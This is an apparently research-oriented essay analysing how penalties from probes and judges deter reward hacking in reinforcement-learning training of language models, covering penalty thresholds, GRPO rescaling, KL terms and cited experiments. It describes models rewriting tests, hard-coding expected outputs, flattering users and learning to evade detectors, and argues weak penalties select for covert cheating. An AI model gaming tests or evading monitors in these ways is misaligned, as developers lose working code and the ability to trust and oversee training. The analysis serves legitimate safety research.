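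The 2026 paper provides a partial test, because it trained models on the same task for 400 updates, with ten runs per setting. With a penalty of 3.0 and either a probe or a language-model judge, most runs ended in cheating. In tests before training, d − e was about 0.41 for the probe and 0.64 for the judge. To deter cheating at that penalty, d − e had to be at least 0.8 at the start of training and at least 0.65 once the model solved 35% of problems. Cheating therefore had the higher expected reward with both detectors, and the longer runs gave it time to spread. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because the detectors were different from those of 2025 and the models also learned to evade them.

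Other results suggest that longer training doesn't always lead to cheating. On the easier set of problems, where some runs never took up cheating even without a penalty, Wong and colleagues extended training from 400 to 800 updates and found almost no change in cheating rates. An agent that steadily improves through honest work may stop making the rare cheating attempts that could grow into a habit. Chance may also have helped keep cheating from taking hold in the 2025 runs. If each of the six runs with the 70% detector and the judge had had a one-in-three chance of taking up cheating, there would still have been about a 9% chance that none of them did.

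### Varying the penalty and the threshold

A probe produces a score between 0 and 1, and the trainer chooses the threshold above which work is flagged. A lower threshold catches more cheating but also flags more honest work. In the 2026 experiments on the coding task, Wong and colleagues varied both the threshold and the penalty, which they set at 1.5, 3.0 or 6.0 (0.5, 1 or 2 times the correctness reward).

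The coding probe was trained on examples of deception and flattery unrelated to programming, with thresholds chosen to give false-positive rates of 1%, 5% and 10%. The actual rates on programming answers were quite different.

| Intended false-positive rate | d on code | e on code | d − e | P must exceed, if q = 0.2 | P must exceed, if q = 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.13 | 0.008 | 0.122 | 19.7 | 16.0 |
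| 5% | 0.51 | 0.096 | 0.414 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| 10% | 0.88 | 0.397 | 0.483 | 5.0 | 4.0 |

By these figures, penalties of 1.5 and 3.0 were too small at every threshold. At the middle threshold, the standard setting, a penalty of 6.0 was just large enough even at the start of training. At the strictest threshold, the trainer would have needed a penalty between 16 and 20.

In Wong and colleagues' experiments, small penalties, and penalties tied to the highest threshold, did nothing to reduce cheating. Cheating in those runs earned more reward even with the occasional penalty, so the model didn't need to evade the detector. Larger penalties and lower thresholds reduced cheating more effectively. Wong and colleagues measured the strength of each setting by dividing the average penalty by the rest of the reward over the first 20 updates. Across settings, this ratio had a correlation of −0.65 with the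 share of runs that ended in cheating or collapsed.

The ratio covers the first 20 updates, before cheating had emerged, so almost all the penalties it includes fell on honest work. The settings that best prevented cheating were generally those that had penalized honest attempts most heavily at the start.

The condition doesn't always predict what happens in an individual run. At the lowest threshold, a penalty of 3.0 should have been too small, yet Wong and colleagues describe a run at that threshold in which cheating never took hold. The probe flagged about 60% of attempts early in that run, all of them honest.

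In a medical task, as expected, the basic penalty did not reduce flattery when it relied on a weak probe. The model earned 1.0 for agreeing with a doctor's answer, and 0.5 for agreeing with a patient's mistaken suggestion when its own answer was wrong. At the stricter of two thresholds, the probe flagged 18% of the answers that flattered the patient and 10% of the others. A penalty of 1.0 therefore lowered the average reward for flattering answers by only about 0.08 more than for other answers, far less than the 0.5 reward for flattery.

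### What an excessive penalty costs

A penalty that is too small lets cheating spread, but a very large one does more harm to honest work when the detector produces false positives. Each honest attempt receives an average penalty of eP, which grows in proportion to P and remains even after the agent stops cheating. A perfect detector would avoid this problem because it would penalize no attempts once cheating had stopped.

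The agent can avoid that cost by giving up on the task. Suppose a trivial answer that makes no attempt at the problem earns the floor reward f and never triggers the detector. Honest work earns more than this only if

eP < q(R − f).

The penalty therefore has an upper limit as well as a lower one. It must be greater than (1 − q)(R − f) ÷ (d − e) to make cheating worse than honest work, and less than q(R − f) ÷ e to keep honest work better than giving up. A penalty can meet both conditions only if e is less than q × d.

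With R = 1, f = 0, d = 0.8 and e = 0.05, any penalty between 0.8 and 8 works for an agent that succeeds 40% of the time. If the agent succeeds only 5% of the time, no penalty works, because it would have to be both above 1.27 and below 1. At a penalty of 1.3, for example, cheating earns −0.04 and honest work earns −0.015, so both are worse than a trivial answer, which earns 0. On problems this hard, the trainer needs a better detector or an easier task.

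Wong and colleagues saw models give up in this way. In one version of their penalty, the deduction was proportional to the probe's score, so nearly every answer lost some reward. When they set the maximum deduction at 6.0, twice the correctness reward, 40% of the runs collapsed, meaning the model either produced correct answers less than half as often as before training or stopped producing them at all. In one collapsed run, the model returned the input unchanged instead of solving the problem, and in another it printed "Hello, world!".

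The collapse is unsurprising because an answer that the probe did not flag could score much better than an honest attempt. The average deduction at the start was close to 3.0, the full reward for a correct solution, while correct solutions added only about 0.6 to the average reward because the model solved about one problem in five. In one run that Wong and colleagues traced, most of the answers to a problem were receiving negative rewards, nearly all the flags were false, and the probe missed a few empty answers. Those empty answers scored above average, so training made them common. Such collapses affected 12 of the project's 670 training runs, and two of those had other causes.

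A large penalty can harm training well before a model gives up. In the coding task, a penalty of 3.0 reduces the reward for a wrongly flagged correct solution to 0.5, the same as for an unflagged failure. A penalty of 6.0 reduces it to −2.5, so training favours the unflagged failure.

If false positives are random, they lower the reward for successes and failures equally on average, so success still earns more than failure, but the difference is harder to learn. With the 70% detector and a penalty of 3.0, false accusations alone gave honest rewards a standard deviation of about 1.4. The difference between passing and failing, which the model was supposed to learn from, gave them a standard deviation of only 1.2 at a 20% success rate.

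False positives that follow a pattern can train the agent to avoid legitimate behavior. *Steering RL Training* points out that GRPO gives one score to a whole answer, so a penalty discourages everything in it, including good programming habits. In the time-zone task, a check that flags edits to the tests, combined with a large enough penalty, would teach the agent not to fix incorrect tests.

The choice of threshold affects how much honest work must suffer for a given amount of deterrence. When the penalty is only just large enough, an honest attempt loses

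(1 − q)(R − f) × e ÷ (d − e)

on average. For the coding probe, with q at 0.2, this comes to 0.16 at the strictest threshold, 0.56 at the middle one and 1.97 at the lowest. Judged by this measure alone, the best policy would be Becker's: flag only the most obvious cheating and penalise it very heavily. Wong and colleagues recommend the opposite, a sensitive detector that accepts many false positives. Their advice makes sense when the penalty is about the size of the reward, because the strictest threshold then catches too little cheating to offset the gain. They didn't try a penalty of 20, and the rescaling in GRPO makes it doubtful that one would have worked as the simple sum suggests.

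False accusations can also weaken the detector. In the run where the probe initially flagged about 60% of attempts and cheating never took hold, the flags fell almost to zero by the end of training. The model's internal activity had shifted so that its honest work no longer triggered the probe. When Wong and colleagues then tested the probe on stored cheating answers, its detection rate had dropped from 89% to 48%.

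## How the training algorithm changes the arithmetic

The thresholds so far compare expected rewards, so they hold exactly for a training algorithm that optimizes the average reward. But GRPO, which Wong and colleagues and Jiang and colleagues both used, rescales rewards before each update. This rescaling can completely cancel the effect of a penalty that is slightly too small, and it limits the effect of a very large one.

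### Why training compares rewards with the average

Suppose the policy gives each action a weight θ(a) and turns the weights into probabilities in the usual way:

π(a) = exp(θ(a)) ÷ Σ exp(θ(b)),

where the sum runs over all actions b. Raising the weight of action a raises its own probability at the rate π(a)(1 − π(a)) and lowers the probability of every other action b at the rate π(a)π(b). If r is the reward after any penalty, the expected reward changes at the rate

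π(a)(1 − π(a))r(a) − Σ π(a)π(b)r(b) = π(a) × (r(a) − r̄),

where the sum now leaves out a. Policy-gradient algorithms, the family to which GRPO belongs, change each weight in proportion to this rate, and so arrive at the simple update rule used in the earlier sections.

Training encourages cheating whenever R − P is above the average reward, even if R − P is negative. A cheat that earns −0.5 becomes more likely if the average is −0.8, which can happen when the trainer deducts a full point for honest failure.

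A language model has too many possible answers to give each a separate weight, so the algorithm works from a sample. For each attempt, it multiplies the advantage by the change in the model's parameters that would make the attempt more likely. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) shows that, to a first approximation, the resulting term changes the logarithm of that attempt's probability by the step size, times the advantage, times the squared length of that parameter change. Only the advantage can be negative, so its sign decides whether the term makes the attempt more or less likely.

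That argument treats each attempt separately, but in practice attempts compete. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) calculates a case in which a shortcut has a probability of 1% and a harder, lower-reward action has 19%. The shortcut at first loses ground to the harder action, only because the agent tries it so rarely, but after enough updates the shortcut takes over.

Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, varied how much honest work contributed to training without changing the reward for cheating. They trained two small models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, on programming problems and let them rewrite the function that tested their solutions. Both models tried this from the start, but their solutions failed the tests they wrote. They then turned to honest work, and later returned to cheating with tests that only printed a success message. When Wu and Tang limited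 the number of correct solutions that could contribute to an update, both models returned to cheating sooner, and lowering the limit from 50 to 10 made this happen earlier still.

### How GRPO rescales rewards

In a group of n answers, GRPO gives answer i the advantage

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation.

Dividing by the standard deviation doesn't change the order of the answers or the sign of any advantage. *Plan-R1* (2025), a paper on trajectory planning, points out that it multiplies each group's influence by one over the group's standard deviation. The division therefore magnifies groups with nearly equal rewards the most.

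For example, a group of eight attempts at one problem might contain two honest successes, three caught cheats and three honest failures. With R = 1 and f = 0, each cheat's reward is 1 − P and the group mean is (5 − 3P) ÷ 8, so the cheats are above the mean when P is below 0.6. The basic condition gives the same threshold because two of the five honest attempts succeeded.

| Penalty P | Advantage of honest successes | Advantage of caught cheats | Advantage of honest failures |
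|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.77 | +0.77 | −1.29 |
| 0.5 | +1.44 | +0.16 | −1.12 |
| 0.6 | +1.55 | 0 | −1.03 |
| 1 | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| 3 | +1.22 | −1.22 | +0.41 |

The last row shows that large penalties have a drawback even with a perfect detector. At P = 3, the cheats pull the group mean below zero, so honest failures have a positive advantage. The gap in advantage between honest success and honest failure, which trains the model to solve the problem, shrinks from 2.58 at P = 0.6 to 0.82. The gap recovers once the model stops cheating.

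On a harder problem, the group may contain no honest success. With four caught cheats and four honest failures, the cheats earn 1 − P and the failures earn 0. The standard deviation is half the difference between these rewards, so for every P below 1 the advantages are +1 for cheating and −1 for failing honestly. A penalty of 0.9 therefore produces the same update as no penalty. At P = 1 all the advantages are zero, and above 1 the signs swap. If the algorithm didn't divide by the standard deviation, a penalty of 0.9 would reduce the advantage for cheating by 90%.

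The same cancellation occurs in any group with only two reward levels. Li and colleagues show that if K of the n answers earn the higher reward, each of those K has an advantage of √((n − K) ÷ K) and each of the others has an advantage of −√(K ÷ (n − K)). Neither formula depends on the difference between the two rewards.

Small groups often contain only two reward levels, or even only two answers. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) notes that in a group of two, rescaling preserves only which answer earned more. Suppose one answer is a caught cheat and the other is honest. At any penalty between 0 and 1, the cheat earns more than an honest failure and less than an honest success. Regardless of the exact penalty in that range, training then favours cheating if honest work succeeds less than half the time and opposes it if honest work succeeds more than half the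 time.

The table below extends this calculation to groups of eight. It assumes that detection is perfect and that cheating is so rare that a group with a cheat contains one cheat and seven honest attempts.

| Honest success rate q | P must exceed, by expected reward | P must exceed, GRPO with groups of 2 | P must exceed, GRPO with groups of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 1 | 1 |
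| 0.4 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.64 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.36 |

GRPO needs a larger penalty than the basic condition on problems that the model usually fails, and a smaller one on problems that it usually solves. With groups of eight, the penalty must be at least 1 when q is less than about 0.22. On such problems, the rule of thumb that the penalty should exceed the full reward is correct when f is zero and detection is perfect. Larger groups move the thresholds closer to those in the second column. Leaving out the division does too. A variant called Dr. GRPO leaves it out, and Li and colleagues show that its average update is proportional to the exact policy gradient.

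Li and colleagues tested the cancellation by reducing the reward for a shortcut instead of penalising it. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on mathematics problems, rewarding it both for correct answers and for negative answers, although only about 5% of the problems had a negative solution. They gave the reward for negative answers weights from 0.1 to 0.5. A weight of 0.1, with 0.9 on correctness, makes the shortcut worth a ninth of a correct answer, as a penalty of about 0.89 would. At every weight, the model ended up giving almost all negative answers, and smaller weights only delayed this. It finally answered 2% to 3% of problems correctly, compared with 31% for a model rewarded only for correctness.

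This agrees with the arithmetic, since a small reward for the shortcut counts in full whenever no answer in the group is correct. But the untrained model solved so few problems that the shortcut may also have had the higher expected reward at first, which could explain the result too. The larger Qwen3-4B avoided the shortcut at a weight of 0.1. It solved more problems than the smaller model when trained on correctness alone, so it would have produced fewer groups without a correct answer.

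Rescaling also affects how fast cheating spreads. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) reduces GRPO to a contest between good and bad answers. If p is the share of bad answers, its rate of change is proportional to

−[p(1 − p)]² × (average advantage of good answers − average advantage of bad answers).

The second factor sets the direction of the change. For the same difference in advantage, the first factor makes the change about 640 times as fast when half the answers are bad as when 1% are.

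### Groups full of cheats and rare detection

Now suppose that all eight attempts cheat and the detector misses two. The two missed cheats each have an advantage of +1.73 and the six caught ones −0.58, whether the penalty is 0.01 or 100. These advantages add up to zero, so the update encourages whatever distinguished the missed cheats from the caught ones, rather than discouraging cheating in general. If the detector catches all eight, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. Once an agent always cheats on a problem, comparing its own attempts at that problem can't make it stop, however large the penalty.

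Very large penalties run into a limit on the size of an advantage. The advantages in a group add up to zero, and their squares add up to n. If one of them is A, the other n − 1 must add up to −A, so their squares add up to at least A² ÷ (n − 1). Hence

A² + A² ÷ (n − 1) ≤ n, which gives |A| ≤ √(n − 1).

In a group of 16, no advantage can be larger than about 3.87 in size, however large the penalty.

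A severe penalty can make up for rare detection when only expected rewards matter, as Becker proposed for crime, but the limit on advantages undermines this. Suppose a group contains eight cheats and eight honest failures, the detector catches 1% of cheats, and the penalty is 200. Cheating earns 1 − 0.01 × 200 = −1 on average, less than the 0 from failing honestly. But 92% of the time the detector catches none of the eight, and each cheat has an advantage of +1. If it catches one, that cheat's advantage is −3.87, while the other seven have +0.27 each because the caught cheat has pulled the mean far below them. Averaged over all outcomes, a cheat's advantage is about +0.90, compared with +1 without any penalty.

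Raising the penalty further barely helps. For a group with this composition, the update would favour cheating even under an unlimited penalty unless the detector caught at least about 16% of cheats. A larger group would help because it would be more likely to contain a caught cheat. If the algorithm did not divide by the standard deviation, the update would follow the expected reward and discourage cheating on average, but nearly all of that effect would come from a few very large updates.

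### How a KL penalty moves the threshold

Many trainers also penalize the model for moving away from a reference model, usually the model as it was before this stage of training. This penalty is β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. With the KL penalty, the best policy cheats gradually less as P rises, instead of switching abruptly from always cheating to never cheating at the threshold.

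Suppose the agent has two actions with fixed expected rewards, cheating and honest work. It cheats with probability c and the reference model with probability c₀. Training maximises

c × r(cheat) + (1 − c) × r(honest) − β[c ln(c ÷ c₀) + (1 − c) ln((1 − c) ÷ (1 − c₀))].

Setting the derivative with respect to c to zero gives

r(cheat) − r(honest) = β ln[(c ÷ (1 − c)) ÷ (c₀ ÷ (1 − c₀))].

With perfect detection, the left-hand side is the extra gain from cheating minus P. Write "odds" for a probability divided by one minus itself. The best policy then cheats less often than a chosen target when

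P > extra gain + β ln(reference odds ÷ target odds).

A penalty exactly equal to the extra gain leaves the agent cheating as often as the reference model. If the reference model cheats 10% of the time and the target is 1%, the reference odds are 11 times the target odds. The penalty must then exceed the extra gain by 0.1 × ln 11, or about 0.24, when β is 0.1, and by only about 0.0024 when β is 0.001.

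The KL charge can also help the trainer. If the reference model cheats only 0.1% of the time and β is 0.1, the penalty can be about 0.23 smaller than the extra gain from cheating and still hold the trained model's cheating rate below 1%. This result describes the policy at which training would settle, and assumes that the honest success rate stays fixed. If the trainer applies the KL charge separately from rescaled rewards, as is common with GRPO, β has to be compared with the difference between the rescaled rewards. In a group with equal numbers of caught cheats and honest failures, this difference is 2 at every penalty below 1, so raising the penalty within that range doesn't make the charge any more effective.

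Jiang and colleagues found that β had little effect when the penalty was strong. At a penalty weight of 10, cheating made up 4.7% of passing solutions with β at 0.1 and 2.8% with β at 0.0001. With the smaller β and no penalty, cheating made up 91.3% of passing solutions. The penalty was so much larger than the possible gain from cheating that neither value of β could have moved the threshold far enough to matter.

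### The HACKTRACE penalty weights

HACKTRACE, the monitor that Jiang and colleagues designed, reads the internal activity a model produces while writing code. As described earlier, the reward in their training runs was the test reward minus a weighted suspicion score, or

R − λψ,

where ψ is the score and λ the weight. Qwen3-8B made eight attempts at one problem in each of 120 updates, and could revise each attempt twice after seeing the test results. The test file was locked, so cheating meant writing the expected outputs into the program or adding special cases for the visible inputs.

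The clearest comparison comes from a mixed setting that included problems with deliberately wrong tests. Honest solutions could not pass those tests, so q was zero. Jiang and colleagues then measured cheating on 60 other problems with correct tests. They ran the same experiment with a self-report monitor, which reads the model's internal activity after it is given the question "Did you respond truthfully?" and the answer "Yes".

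| Weight λ | Cheating share of passes, HACKTRACE | Cheating share of passes, self-report | Honest passes per attempt, HACKTRACE | Honest passes per attempt, self-report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81.6% | 81.6% | 8.2% | 8.2% |
| 0.5 | 81.3% | 52.5% | 9.5% | 17.3% |
| 1 | 29.8% | 38.8% | 23.1% | 20.7% |
| 10 | 2.7% | 4.4% | 27.4% | 28.5% |

Each penalised result is an average over 16 runs. The difference between the monitors is clear only at 0.5, where the self-report penalty did better by 28.8 percentage points (95% interval 7.9 to 49.9).

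Jiang and colleagues explain that small weights fail because detected cheats still rank above honest failures, and their average suspicion scores can be used to check this. At a weight of 0.5, HACKTRACE gave successful cheats a score of 0.88 and failed attempts 0.16, so a cheat kept a reward of 0.56 and a failure received −0.08. On the problems with wrong tests, this matches the group of caught cheats and honest failures, and under GRPO the penalty would have reduced the advantage of cheating very little.

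At a weight of 1, a cheat earned 0.11 on average and a failure −0.05, so cheating still ranked above failing. But on problems with correct tests, a cheat now earned less than an honest success, which kept about 0.99. If honest work passed three times in ten, it averaged about 0.26, still more than the cheat. Problems with correct tests therefore discouraged cheating while those with wrong tests encouraged it, which fits the intermediate result of 29.8%. At a weight of 10, a cheat with a similar score would have ranked far below a failure on both kinds of problem.

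The same calculation helps to explain why, in the longer runs at a weight of 1, cheating disappeared under HACKTRACE but not under the self-report monitor. Under the self-report monitor, cheats scored only 0.67 and so kept a reward of 0.33, while honest work earned about 0.19. Cheating therefore still earned more on average, even where the tests were correct. Between updates 260 and 360, honest passes made up 21.3% of attempts under HACKTRACE and 12.5% under the self-report penalty. The average cheating share across the self-report runs was 50.9%, but the runs differed so much that the 95% interval extends from 17.5% to 83.8%.

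At a weight of 0.5, HACKTRACE deducted more from cheats than the self-report monitor did, yet models trained with it cheated more, and the gap widened with further training to 94.8% against 40.9%. Both monitors left cheats ranked above failures, so ranking can't explain the difference. Jiang and colleagues give no reason for it, but they caution that the order of rewards alone doesn't determine a GRPO update, because the distances between rewards also affect the advantages.

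Unlike a fixed penalty, a graded suspicion score can also create differences in reward among honest failures. Suppose all eight attempts in a group fail honestly, seven with a score of 0.1 and one with 0.2. The attempt with the higher score gets an advantage of −2.65, the most negative possible in a group of eight, whether λ is 0.01 or 10. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) proves more generally that when every attempt in a group fails and a small added term accounts for nearly all the differences in reward, the term's multiplier cancels. In that paper's experiments, a term with a multiplier of roughly 0.1 produced advantages between 5 and 9 in magnitude. Lowering λ is therefore an unreliable way to protect honest work from a noisy monitor.

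Raising λ can make the model give up on the task, as the previous section described. In ten longer runs with correct tests and a weight of 10, the self-report penalty deducted an average of 1.99 from honest passing solutions late in the first 120 updates, twice the reward for passing. The share of attempts containing no program rose from 41% at update 120 to 90% at update 360, and honest passes fell from 18.5% to 2.2%. HACKTRACE deducted only 0.05 from honest passing solutions, and 21.8% of attempts in its runs still passed honestly at the end. A self-report monitor trained on more complete labels avoided the decline, so the problem was the scores the first version gave honest work, not the use of self-reports.

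### Order and size

If rescaling removes so much of a penalty's size, perhaps only its effect on the ranking matters. Ono and colleagues partly support this idea. They estimate how far the final layer of a reward model, a learned grader trained on human preferences, would have to change to flip the sign of each answer's advantage. They then reduce the influence of answers whose signs flip easily. In tests on summarising text and following instructions, this method produced better answers than competing methods in most settings. The experiments show that unreliable signs are worth addressing. However, they did not include a penalty for caught cheating, and they used Dr. GRPO, which preserves the size of differences in reward.

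A trainer needs to set the penalty some margin above the threshold, because the threshold depends on how many honest attempts happen to succeed. In the group of two honest successes, three caught cheats and three honest failures, a penalty of 0.61 gives the cheats a slightly negative advantage. If one of the successes had failed instead, the threshold would have been 0.8, and the same penalty would have given them a positive advantage.

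Wu and Tang test this more directly by varying the strength of a penalty within GRPO. Their method, Advantage Modification, starts from pairs of sentences that contrast taking shortcuts with doing a job properly. The average difference in a model's internal activity between the two kinds of sentence gives a "shortcut direction", and they score each attempt by how far its activity lies along that direction. They then convert the scores into z, the number of standard deviations above or below the group's average, and penalise only attempts with a positive z. A two-sided rule would also have rewarded unusually low scores, which the model could have achieved by learning to suppress its score.

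They compared two forms of the penalty, both controlled by a strength α:

- additive: r − α × z
- multiplicative: r × (1 − α × s(z)), where s(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−z)).

Before the penalty, a successful cheat earned 3.5 and an honest failure that compiled earned 0.5. For a cheat one standard deviation above the average score, s(z) is 0.73. Under the multiplicative form, α = 1 reduces its reward to 0.94, which is still above the honest failure's, while α = 2 reduces it to −1.62. No penalised attempt has a positive reward at α = 2, because s(z) is at least 0.5 for all of them.

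Under the multiplicative penalty, Phi-4-mini's cheating rate fell from 84.0% to 24.9% as α rose from 1 to 2, and stronger penalties brought little further improvement. This is what one would expect if the effect came mainly from how the penalty ranks cheats against honest failures. The additive results also fit this explanation. With α at 2, the same cheat keeps a reward of 1.5, well above an honest failure, and Phi-4-mini still cheated 64.8% of the time. Qwen3 models showed a similar gap, cheating 44% to 48% of the time under the additive form and 16% to 18% under the multiplicative one. Wu and Tang instead attribute the gap to the multiplicative form concentrating the penalty on high-reward cheats and largely sparing attempts that earned little. Both explanations may be correct, since the two forms differ in the size of the penalty as well as in the ranking they produce.

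The size of the penalty does affect honest work. When Wu and Tang raised α to 5 in the additive form, the model solved fewer problems, which they attribute to larger deductions from legitimate attempts.

They also argue that the penalty must be applied before GRPO's rescaling, so that the group's mean and standard deviation reflect it. But in a group of four caught cheats and four honest failures, rescaling then removes the effect of any penalty below 1. Subtracting the penalty from the rescaled advantage would preserve the penalty's size, but the advantages would no longer add up to zero.

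Scoring attempts relative to their group also lets some cheating go unpenalized. In a group where every attempt cheats, those with below-average shortcut scores avoid the penalty and keep the full reward of 3.5, while the rest lose reward. The update then encourages the cheats that the detector scores lowest.

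## Why a penalty that is too small favours better cheating

The calculations so far gave every cheat on a task the same detection rate. In practice an agent can cheat in many ways, and a detector catches some of them more often than others. A penalty that fails to stop cheating may then still change which kind of cheating the agent settles on. The argument that it will favour the kind the detector misses has four premises:

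1. Cheating still earns more than honest work after the penalty.
2. Some ways of cheating trigger the detector less often than others.
3. The agent tries enough of them during training for the difference to show up in its rewards.
4. The detector stays the same throughout training.

If all four conditions hold, cheats that escape the detector score higher than those it flags, so each update makes undetected cheats more common, even if the agent isn't trying to hide anything.

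### A model with an overt and a covert cheat

Suppose honest work earns 0.5 on average. The agent can also cheat overtly, which earns 1 but always triggers the detector, leaving 1 − P after the penalty. A covert cheat would earn 0.9 on average, because it sometimes fails, and the detector would never catch it. The agent has not found the covert cheat yet, but its attempts vary, so an overt cheat will occasionally turn out to be a covert one.

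Let each strategy's share of attempts, x, change at the rate

x × (its reward − average reward).

Biologists use this equation, called the replicator equation, to describe competing types in a population. It is simpler than the update rule in the earlier sections.

Start with 60% honest attempts and 40% overt cheats. At P = 0.3, overt cheating earns 0.7, so it spreads and keeps producing variants for as long as training lasts. At P = 0.8 it earns 0.2 and dies out, and the total amount of cheating along the way is finite. If c is the overt share, the average reward is 0.5 − c(P − 0.5), so the logarithm of the honest share rises at the rate c(P − 0.5). Over the whole of training it rises from ln 0.6 to 0. The overt shares therefore add up to

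ln(1 ÷ 0.6) ÷ (P − 0.5) = 0.51 ÷ 0.3 ≈ 1.7.

The agent produces only as many overt cheats as it would by cheating overtly without pause for 1.7 units of time, so few that a covert variant may never appear among them.

The table shows the model over 20 units of time, assuming that the agent finds the covert cheat on average once for every ten units of time it spends cheating overtly.

| Penalty P | Reward for overt cheating | Total overt cheating, in time units | Chance of finding the covert cheat | What wins if the agent finds it |
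|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 18.2 | 84% | Overt cheating |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 15.6 | 79% | Covert cheating |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 8.0 | 55% | Covert cheating |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 4.2 | 35% | Covert cheating |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.7 | 16% | Covert cheating |
| 1 | 0 | 1.0 | 10% | Covert cheating |

The agent is most likely to discover the covert cheat by chance when there is no penalty, but it then gains nothing by switching to it, because overt cheating yields more reward. The covert cheat yields more than the overt one only when P is above 0.1. So in this model, penalties between 0.1 and 0.5 favour better cheating. They are large enough to make escaping the detector worthwhile but too small to end the overt cheating from which covert variants come.

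An offsetting penalty, above 0.5, makes the agent less likely to discover the covert cheat but doesn't stop the cheat from spreading once discovered, because it earns 0.4 more than honest work whatever P is. A larger penalty even speeds its spread. At P = 0.8, the covert cheat competes mainly with honest attempts that earn 0.5, and takes about 17 time units to grow from 0.1% of attempts to half. At P = 0.3, it competes with overt cheats that earn 0.7, and takes about 35 time units.

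To rule out cheating, the penalty must be large enough to deter every cheat the agent can reach. If the detector caught the covert cheat 10% of the time and never flagged honest work, P would have to exceed 0.4 ÷ 0.1 = 4. At a detection rate of 1%, P would have to exceed 40, and if the detector never caught the cheat, no penalty would be enough.

Applying the penalty earlier reduces the total more than making the penalty larger. If overt cheating began at 1% of attempts instead of 40%, the total under a penalty of 0.8 would be about 0.03 time units, roughly a fiftieth as much. Raising the penalty from 0.8 to 1 cuts the total by only two fifths.

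The model is too optimistic in one respect. Under the update rule of the earlier sections, overt cheating fades more and more slowly as it becomes rare, so its total keeps rising slowly and the agent gets more chances to find a variant. (A covert cheat would also take longer to spread if it starts out rare.) GRPO's rescaling adds to the problem, because in a group made up entirely of cheats, even a tiny penalty favours the undetected ones as strongly as a huge penalty does.

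### Marginal deterrence

Some cheats also earn more than others, and a flat penalty takes the same amount from each. Suppose the grader in the time-zone task gave credit for each of the twelve tests, and an honest program passed six and earned 0.5. The agent could write the expected answers to two failing tests into its program and earn 0.67, or replace the whole test file and earn 1. With a perfect detector and a flat penalty of 0.4, the small cheat would earn 0.27 and the large one 0.6. The penalty would deter only the small cheat, because the large one would still earn more than honest work.

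The economist George Stigler wrote about this problem in 1970, in reply to the idea that the state should simply punish severely. If a thief loses a hand for stealing five dollars, he might as well steal five thousand. Stigler called the missing incentive marginal deterrence. Bentham had made the same point in his third rule, which says that when a person could commit either of two offences, the punishments should lead him to prefer the lesser.

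This matters most to a trainer who can't use a penalty large enough to stop cheating entirely. In the example, the small cheat becomes the better choice only if the penalty for replacing the test file exceeds the penalty for the small cheat by more than 0.33, the difference in reward. A penalty proportional to the reward achieves this only if it exceeds the whole reward. A 60% penalty, for example, leaves 0.27 for the small cheat and 0.4 for the large one. Wu and Tang's multiplicative penalty does exceed the whole reward at its stronger settings, so among equally suspicious attempts, the cheats that earned the most before the penalty end up with the lowest reward after it.

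When detection rates differ as well, a cheat that earns Rᵢ and gets caught at the rate dᵢ is worth Rᵢ − dᵢP. A flat penalty therefore favours the cheat that best combines high reward with low detection. If honest work is never flagged, the trainer could deter each cheat by setting its penalty above its extra gain divided by dᵢ. For the same gain, a cheat that is caught less often then needs a larger penalty. But this works only for cheats that the trainer already knows about and can tell apart.

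### What hackable rewards imply for added penalties

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) proves that adding penalties can almost never remove every loophole from a reward. The paper defines two reward functions as hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. One function can be the true reward and the other the reward used in training, including any penalties. If the agent can adopt any policy, and neither function gives every policy the same total reward, the two are unhackable only if they rank all policies in the same order.

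This is because an agent can mix its actions, and the expected reward of a mixture is a weighted average of the rewards for those actions. Two reward functions can both score cheating below failing but differ in how far below, and they will then rank some mixtures differently.

Suppose a problem has three possible answers: a correct program, a wrong program and a rewritten test file. The developers value these at 1, 0 and −1, while training gives them 1, 0 and 1 − P, where P is the penalty. At P = 1.5, a policy that writes the correct program 40% of the time and rewrites the tests 60% of the time earns an average of 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1, which is more than the 0 earned by a policy that always writes the wrong program. The developers would prefer the second policy, because they value the first at 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2.

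At P = 3 the penalty is too large. A policy that is correct 60% of the time and cheats 40% of the time earns −0.2, less than a policy that always fails, although the developers value it at +0.2. Only P = 2 ranks every mixture of outcomes as the developers do. A task with several kinds of cheat would need the exact penalty for each.

Skalse and colleagues show that the result still holds if one considers only policies close to the best, or only policies that almost always choose the same action. It fails for a finite list of policies. Their example is a robot with three rooms to clean, all equally important to its owner. The robot gets a reward for cleaning the attic and the bedroom but none for the kitchen. If it must either clean each room or leave it, a worse result never earns more reward, but this changes once the robot can clean a room with some probability. Cleaning only the attic then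 earns 1, while cleaning the kitchen every time and the attic nine times in ten earns 0.9, although the owner would much prefer the latter. Language models choose by probability, so the stricter result applies to them.

However, unhackability is a much stronger condition than a trainer needs. In the example with P = 1.5, the policy with the highest training reward always writes the correct program, which is what the developers want. The condition for an offsetting penalty is weaker and can hold even when the reward is hackable. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that a hackable reward is far from certain to be hacked, and that their definition is arguably too strict.

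Raising P therefore changes which policies the reward misranks, but it can't make the reward safe under unlimited optimisation. Skalse and colleagues conclude that preventing hacking requires limiting either the available policies or the amount of optimisation. Their proof assumes that the reward depends only on what the agent does. A probe's penalty also depends on the agent's internal activity, so the same answer can receive different penalties at different points in training.

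### Whether cheats differ, and whether agents find the difference

Jiang and colleagues collected 963 cheating solutions from nine groups of training runs. The detector used for the penalty in each run gave 109 of them, or 11%, a suspicion score below 0.5. A different detector also scored those 109 as borderline. So cheats vary in how easy they are to detect, and some are hard for more than one detector to catch.

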